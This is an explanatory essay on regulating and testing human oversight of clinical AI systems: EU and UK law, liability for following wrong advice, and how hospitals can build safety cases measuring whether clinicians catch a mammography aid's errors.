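Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

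Awareness of a bias does not necessarily prevent it, and Article 14 sets no maximum for how often overseers may miss the system's errors.

Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must tell the provider and suspend use. The requirement for support could affect staffing, because overseers need time as well as authority to question an alert.

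Under the EU's AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. This includes most AI software that informs diagnosis or treatment, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation generally places such software above the lowest risk class. The provider must meet the requirements of both laws, but can show that it does so in a single assessment.

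The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, and from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including certain systems in courts, policing and public benefits. That list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a triage tool that is also a medical device may have to comply by the earlier date. Medical-device law applies in the meantime.

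In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a further change, moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law of this kind. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate modern AI systems and put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has said it intends to put more software in higher risk classes. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026.

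England also has two clinical-safety standards for health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both kinds of organisation must keep a log of hazards, produce a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who has to be a registered clinician.

DCB0160 comes closer than the American exemption to addressing reliance, because it requires the hospital to examine risks in its own setting. Suppose a hospital installs a chest X-ray system and lets junior doctors act on its output at night. The hospital would have to consider the risk that they would miss a collapsed lung because the system did not flag it, even if the manufacturer had tested the system only with consultants. But the standard does not prescribe an experiment to measure that risk, so a hospital could record "clinician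 reviews all images" as a safeguard without testing whether the review works.

### Green's objection

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they expect people to notice an algorithm's errors and override it when appropriate. Research on how people use algorithms suggests that people often cannot do this. Green argues that such policies may then do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms.

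The policies can also shift blame. If an agency buys a poor risk score and tells caseworkers to use their judgment, it can hold them responsible when a child is hurt. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on such oversight. It allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and that the report containing it carried written warnings about the score's limits. The court did not require evidence that judges who read the warnings would give the score the right weight.

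Defenders of oversight can reply that people sometimes correct a system, given the right conditions. Screeners in Allegheny County, who had the correct records and the authority to disagree, investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. In Kenya, officers left far fewer red alerts unresolved after Penda coached them and made the software faster. They improved at acting on advice rather than at resisting bad advice, but the result shows that management can change how people use a system. Removing the human would also remove the corrections people make.

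The two positions overlap, since Green does not propose leaving decisions to algorithms. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that any oversight they propose will work, and to submit both to public review before deployment. The positions differ on what should happen when that evidence is missing. Green's proposal would bar the agency from going ahead, while the AI Act lets a deployer comply by assigning trained and supported staff, regardless of how many of the system's errors they would catch.

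Green's position is the stronger one where a system's errors are serious and users are unlikely to notice them, as when the system fails to mark a cancer. It is weaker where errors are easy to spot, or where delay does serious harm because existing care is poor. A clinic without specialists might reasonably introduce a system while still measuring how well staff oversee it.

### Who is liable for wrong advice

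A clinician who follows wrong advice can be liable for negligence. American courts generally ask whether she did what a reasonably competent professional would have done (the standard of care) and, if not, whether that failure caused the injury. If a system recommends ten times the usual dose of a drug and she prescribes it, she will find it hard to defend herself by pointing to the software. She has a much better defence if the system recommends the usual treatment and it turns out to be wrong for that patient.

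Rejecting a system's advice can also lead to liability. A doctor who overrules a correct warning about a drug allergy may have to explain why, and a stored copy of the warning will help the patient's lawyer. She isn't negligent merely because the warning was correct, since a competent doctor might also have overruled it. But as more doctors use such systems, courts may come to expect a competent doctor to consult them.

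In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how jurors might judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's advice. In their experiment with about 2,000 American adults, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted advice to give standard care than if she had rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect her in the same way. Participants were responding to short written cases, not delivering verdicts, but the results suggest that the trauma clinicians who feared overruling a recorded recommendation had some reason for their fear.

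Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for their own failures, such as ignoring a known fault or not training staff. In the UK, a claim over treatment in an NHS hospital normally goes against the NHS body rather than the individual doctor.

Claims against developers are harder in the United States, where courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A developer may also argue that it left the final decision to a doctor, who was supposed to review the advice. The condition that exempts software from FDA regulation could therefore help its developer in court, although a patient's lawyer could answer that the developer knew doctors would not review the advice properly.

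The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Where technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if the patient shows that it is likely. The patient may still struggle if a doctor acted on the system's advice, because the developer can argue that the doctor would have made the same mistake without it. Evidence of how often doctors make that mistake with and without the system's wrong advice would help a court decide.

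## How to show that user and system are safe together

A hospital can find out how often its doctors follow wrong advice without waiting for a lawsuit. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power present this kind of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument starts with a top claim, such as "this alert is safe to use on our wards at night", and breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true. Each smaller claim rests on evidence, such as a test result. The protocol for *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes how to build a safety case. The researchers will list the hazards, turn them into requirements for the software and its screen, and then test the system in simulation, timing how quickly staff recognise an emergency and act.

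Published safety work often covers the software more thoroughly than how people use it. According to *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, existing templates help developers argue that the AI itself is safe but do not fully address how clinicians interact with it.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, developed part of a safety case for a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. In 984,269 data points from intensive-care records, doctors made one of these decisions 21,489 times. The program would have recommended one 20,079 times, and 18,929 times after the researchers retrained it with penalties for such decisions.

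Some improvement was to be expected, because the researchers penalised the same four decisions they later counted. Doctors may also have had good reasons for some of these decisions, such as tolerating low blood pressure in a patient who was otherwise fairly well. The analysis does not show whether a doctor would reject the remaining hazardous recommendations. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

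### A case for a mammography aid

The British trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) shows why a safety case needs explicit claims about users. Without CAD, readers failed to recall a woman with cancer in 741 of 2,994 readings, and CAD had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) calculated that the miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3% if readers had acted on every correct mark and otherwise behaved as before. A developer who argued from the software's accuracy alone would have promised this improvement of ten percentage points, but the miss rate did not fall significantly. Readers dismissed some correct marks and missed some cancers that they had found without CAD.

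Suppose a screening clinic wants to introduce a mammography aid. The clinic's top claim might be that readers who use this version of the system will miss no more cancers than they would without it, and will recall few extra healthy women. The table breaks this claim down. The limits in it are illustrative, and the clinic would have to set its own.

| Claim | Limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
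| The system catches most cancers in this clinic's patients | At least 90% | Running the system on current patients without showing readers its output |
| Readers act on correct marks | They miss at most 8% of the cancers that the system catches | Reader tests |
| Readers still search unmarked areas | They miss at most 60% of the cancers that the system misses (50% unaided) | Reader tests with known system misses |
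| Readers reject most false marks | They recall at most one extra healthy woman per 100 | Reader tests, then recall rates in practice |
| Readers' skill does not decay | Unaided sensitivity stays within three points of its starting level | Repeated tests without the system |

The limits for missed cancers use the rates from the worked example, in which unaided readers missed 14%. If the software and readers only just met the first three limits, they would miss 8% of the 90% of cancers that the software marks and 60% of the 10% that it doesn't, or 13.2% of all cancers. If readers instead missed 70% of the unmarked cancers, the total would be 14.2% and the top claim would fail, even though the software met its limit.

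The clinic should check the claim about false marks. When Alberdi and colleagues analysed the British trial one mammographic feature at a time, they found that false marks made readers more likely to judge harmless features cancerous. This effect was larger than the benefit of correct marks in classifying real cancers. In about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer, with or without CAD, the reader had picked out the wrong place. A reader test should therefore record where the reader saw a cancer as well as whether she recalled the woman.

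The claim about skill matters because clinicians must work without the software when it breaks down and, every day, must catch the cancers it misses. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skill decays, so the clinic needs to test its own clinicians.

### Why ordinary use gives little evidence on unmarked cancers

If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the system misses 10% of cancers, it misses one cancer in every 2,000 examinations. A clinic would need 200,000 examinations to observe readers on 100 such cases, which would take ten years at 20,000 examinations a year.

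If users also miss 60% of the cases in a sample of 100 system misses, the margin of error on that rate is about 10 points either way, barely enough to tell 60% from 70%. With only 20 system misses, the margin is over 20 points, which is too wide to settle the question. Evidence about false flags accumulates far faster, because a system with 90% specificity produces 100 of them in about 1,000 examinations.

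A real service would face the same shortage. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, ran a mammography system silently alongside the usual readers in Birmingham for eight months. The readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. A system that missed 10% of those cancers would have provided about eight missed cancers to study.

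Early records can also make the reader and system look safer together than they are. If both miss a cancer, nobody knows until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. In the first months, nearly all of the system's known misses are cancers that a reader caught, so the conditional miss rate (the share of the system's misses that the reader also misses) seems close to zero.

Longer follow-up makes it harder to tell which missed cancers result from a reader's reliance on the system. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's mammography system on past examinations of 115,973 British women (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). It caught 91% of the cancers that readers had found at screening, but only 54% of all those diagnosed within 39 months. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the original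 images, and missing an invisible cancer is not evidence that a reader relied on the system. Specialists would have to review the images to decide which of the missed cancers a careful reader could have caught.

### Silent running

Before anyone relies on the system, a clinic can run it on current patients while hiding its output from the staff who treat them. Researchers call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients. The mix of ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for this, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91.

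Silent running can also expose mistakes in how developers selected past patients for their tests. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, warns that developers may have excluded patients using facts that nobody knows at the time of the prediction. For example, a developer might test a sepsis model only on patients who stayed for at least two days, but a nurse cannot tell on admission which patients will stay that long.

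Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at 12 London screening sites belonging to two services. After about two weeks, they found it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They had chosen its threshold using examinations from about 2016, and both the machines and the readers' habits had changed since. After they raised the threshold, the system would have recalled 6.7% and 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for first readers at both services. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the readers, so the second service would have needed another adjustment before going live.

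A silent trial cannot measure reliance because readers do not see the system's output. It does give the clinic information for the later stages: a record of how its readers perform unaided, how often they and the system miss the same cancers, and the start of a collection of system misses. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites research that found no formal guidance for silent trials, so a clinic should decide in advance which results would stop it from going further.

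### Reader tests with known system errors

Several hospitals can overcome the shortage of system misses by building an enriched test set, which pools the cancers that the system missed and mixes them with ordinary cases. If 20 readers each judge a set containing 40 system misses, they produce 800 readings of missed cancers within days. These readings are not independent, because they concern only 40 cancers, so including many different cancers is better than having many people read a few.

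When readers review the cases with and without the system, in random order, the clinic can measure the conditional and unaided miss rates it has to compare, and the share of false marks that readers accept.

Enrichment may lead the study to understate the harm from the system's errors, because readers who see so much cancer may search harder than they do at work, as in the laboratory experiments. The choice of cancers can have the opposite effect. Most of the system's misses collected during silent running are cancers that an unaided reader found, so they are probably easier than average, and the system has more chances to turn a correct reading into a miss.

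Frequent system errors may make readers more or less suspicious. Alberdi and colleagues describe an experiment by Zheng's team in which seven radiologists read mammograms under five conditions, four of them with CAD marks of varying accuracy. When the marks were less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas. A clinic could test how error frequency affects its own readers by giving half of them a set in which the system misses 10% of cancers and the other half a set in which it misses 50%. If the conditional miss rate is much higher in the 10% group, reliance probably increases as errors become rarer, and the figure from the 50% set is too optimistic.

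Planting test cases in normal work would avoid much of this bias. Alberdi and colleagues suggest adding occasional fictitious cases with wrong CAD output to remind readers that the system can fail, though they expect controversy. Planted cases would also let a clinic measure reliance. If each of 20 readers met one planted system miss a month, the clinic would have 100 readings of such misses in five months. Airports already test baggage screeners by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A clinic would have to make sure that no woman received a letter because of a planted case, and that readers could not recognise the planted cases.

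### First use with patients

The next step is supervised use by a few readers. A second reader who cannot see the system's output should check every case to catch mistakes caused by the system before they affect the patient.

Under DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage, researchers should report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice, what errors occurred and how users' performance changed with practice. The guideline covers only reporting, so a study can follow it and still be badly designed. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends recording from the start how clinicians review, override or act on advice, instead of waiting until a model has proved accurate.

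A few thousand examinations will include only one or two system misses, so this stage cannot test the claim about unmarked areas directly. It can show whether readers search before they look at the marks, how long they spend on unmarked images, and whether they use the marks as the designers intended. In their 2005 study, Alberdi and colleagues filmed readers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Readers put considerable effort into working out why CAD had marked a spot, which a log of final decisions would not have shown.

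### A randomised comparison that follows users over time

A randomised trial in live care tests the top claim, but it still contains few system misses. In the MASAI trial, about 53,000 women had their mammograms read with AI. At the rates assumed above, a group of that size would include about 26 system misses.

Users' habits may also change during a trial. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They distinguish four effects, which the invented figures below illustrate.

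| Reader's past use of the system | System on for this case? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 80% |
| None | Yes | 88% |
| Every case for a year | Yes | 84% |
| Every case for a year | No | 76% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain when a reader first receives help, here 8 points. The *habituation effect* is the change from getting used to the help, a loss of 4 points. The *global effect* is the sum of the two, 4 points, which is what a clinic gains from the system after a year. The *skilling effect* is the change in what readers can do without the system, also a loss of 4 points.

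A trial that switches the system on and off at random for the same readers could overstate the system's benefit, as some colonoscopy trials may have done. If alternating use changed readers as much as constant use did, the results after a year would be 84% with the system and 76% without it. The measured benefit would be 8 points, twice the true benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning users to one of four schedules: always having the system, never having it, starting at different times, or stopping at different times. Comparing new starters with long-term users gives the habituation effect, and comparing those who have just stopped with those who never started gives the skilling effect. The four-schedule design gives less precise estimates, however. If a clinic cares only about the global effect, a trial with just the "always" and "never" groups can estimate it with fewer users.

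### Monitoring

Once the system is in routine use, the easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that users reject. It is almost impossible to interpret on its own. Suppose a hospital system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, and the override rate falls from 12% to 6%. The table shows two possible reasons.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong ones followed |
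|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80 | 40 | 12% | 20 |
| Later, with a better system | 40 | 32 | 28 | 6% | 8 |
| Later, with less attentive users | 100 | 40 | 20 | 6% | 60 |

To tell whether the system has improved or users have become less attentive, the hospital has to count overrides separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. That requires checking the recommendations users accepted as well as those they rejected. Reviewers who checked a random 200 of the 940 accepted recommendations would find about two wrong ones if the system had improved, and about 13 if users had become less attentive. This method works for errors that a reviewer can recognise from the record. For missed cancers, it would require far too many cases, so a screening clinic needs planted cases or repeated reader tests.

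A sharp fall in the time readers spend per case, particularly on images without marks, can be an early warning. A manager should find out the cause, which may simply be that readers have become faster with practice. Steady times are only mildly reassuring, since the readers in the eye-tracking study missed more cancers although they seemed to keep searching.

Testing readers without the system, perhaps twice a year, would show whether their skill is declining. Each round needs different cases of similar difficulty, because readers remember striking images. If some readers at the clinic do not use the system, the clinic should test a few of them too. If both groups' scores fell, that would suggest the new cases were harder.

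Incident reports supply details that statistics cannot, such as an alert that appeared after the patient had left. A clinic can also look for errors that staff did not notice by reviewing every interval cancer to check whether the system had marked it and whether the cancer was visible.

Even good monitoring will leave some questions open. Kelly and colleagues' silent run included 9,266 examinations and 73 cancers, and its results varied greatly from week to week. They estimate that checking whether the system performs as well as a human reader in one subgroup, such as an ethnic minority, takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations of women in that subgroup. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

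### When to reopen the case

A software update that makes the system more accurate can make the user and system together less safe. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, mostly in dense tissue, where readers have learned to search for themselves. Readers miss 50 of those 100 and 8% of the 900 the system marks, for a total of 122. The new version misses only 80, but many of these appear as calcium deposits, which readers have stopped searching for because the old version always marked them. If readers miss 60 of the 80 and 8% of the 920 the system marks, the total rises to about 134.

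The hospital should therefore reopen the safety case whenever an update changes the system's output, even if average accuracy improves. It can run the old and new versions on stored patient cases and give readers only those where the outputs differ. If none differ, as should happen after a change to the login screen, the hospital does not need to test readers again.

Changes around the software matter as much as changes to it. In the older images that Kelly and colleagues analysed, their system would have recalled 6.3% of women examined on one model of mammography machine and 10.9% on its successor. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. A new threshold changes which cancers the system marks, so it should also trigger a reader test, as should a change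 in who uses the system or a decision to drop the second reader.

A language model on a remote server may change without the hospital's knowledge. The contract should require the supplier to give notice and to keep the old version available until the hospital has tested the new one.

### Who does what

Developers usually write the safety case, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety. They are the right people to supply evidence about the software, including the kinds of cases it gets wrong. They can also collect cases the system missed from all their customers. One clinic that examined 20,000 women a year would find ten such cases, but twenty clinics of that size would find about 200, enough for a good test set.

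A developer cannot know how tired a particular hospital's readers are or whether they still search unmarked images, so the hospital has to provide that evidence. It also has to give staff time for the tests and name someone with the authority to switch the system off. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS service that did part of this work by running a chest X-ray system in shadow mode and using the findings to prepare its own safety case under England's DCB0160 standard.

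An outside assessor, such as a regulator's approved body or a university team, should check the argument and keep the test cases secret so the developer cannot tune the software to them.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the EU's monitoring requirements do not settle how to divide responsibility when a person and an AI system reach a decision together. Meeting the legal minimum may therefore leave nobody responsible for the conditional miss rate. The hospital is best placed to take on that responsibility because only it can observe the users and change how they work, but it will need the developer's collection of misses to measure the rate.

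### Objections

Safety cases can become exercises in persuasion, because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe and can easily stop after gathering evidence that supports this. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that those who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as mere paperwork.

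*Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation's reply that writing a case down exposes hidden assumptions, which others can then question. This helps only if someone does question them and has the power to reject the case. A hospital can make this more likely by stating in advance what result would refute each claim, as the limits in the mammography table do, and by asking the outside assessor to look for evidence against the case.

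Cost is a fair objection to some of the stages. *AI as an intervention* acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive and recommends silent trials as an earlier check. A reader test is fairly cheap, since 20 readers judging 200 cases twice, at a minute per judgment, would spend about 133 hours in total. A small hospital could not spare that for every product, but it could join a regional test and then check only what differs locally, such as its machines and staffing.

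Testing also takes time, during which patients go without a tool that might help them. Suppose that a tool has a 70% chance of preventing 20 missed cancers a year in a region and a 30% chance of causing 20, and that nobody would notice the harm without a test. Introducing it at once prevents eight missed cancers a year on average. Waiting six months for a test gives up four of these, but if the test reliably identifies a harmful tool, the region can expect to prevent 14 a year afterwards. That is six more than without the test, so the region makes up the loss in eight months. If the chance of benefit is 95%, making up the loss takes nine years. A long delay is therefore hard to justify for a tool that is very likely to help, especially where patients would otherwise see no specialist. Hospitals in such places could reasonably start supervised use while the reader tests continue.
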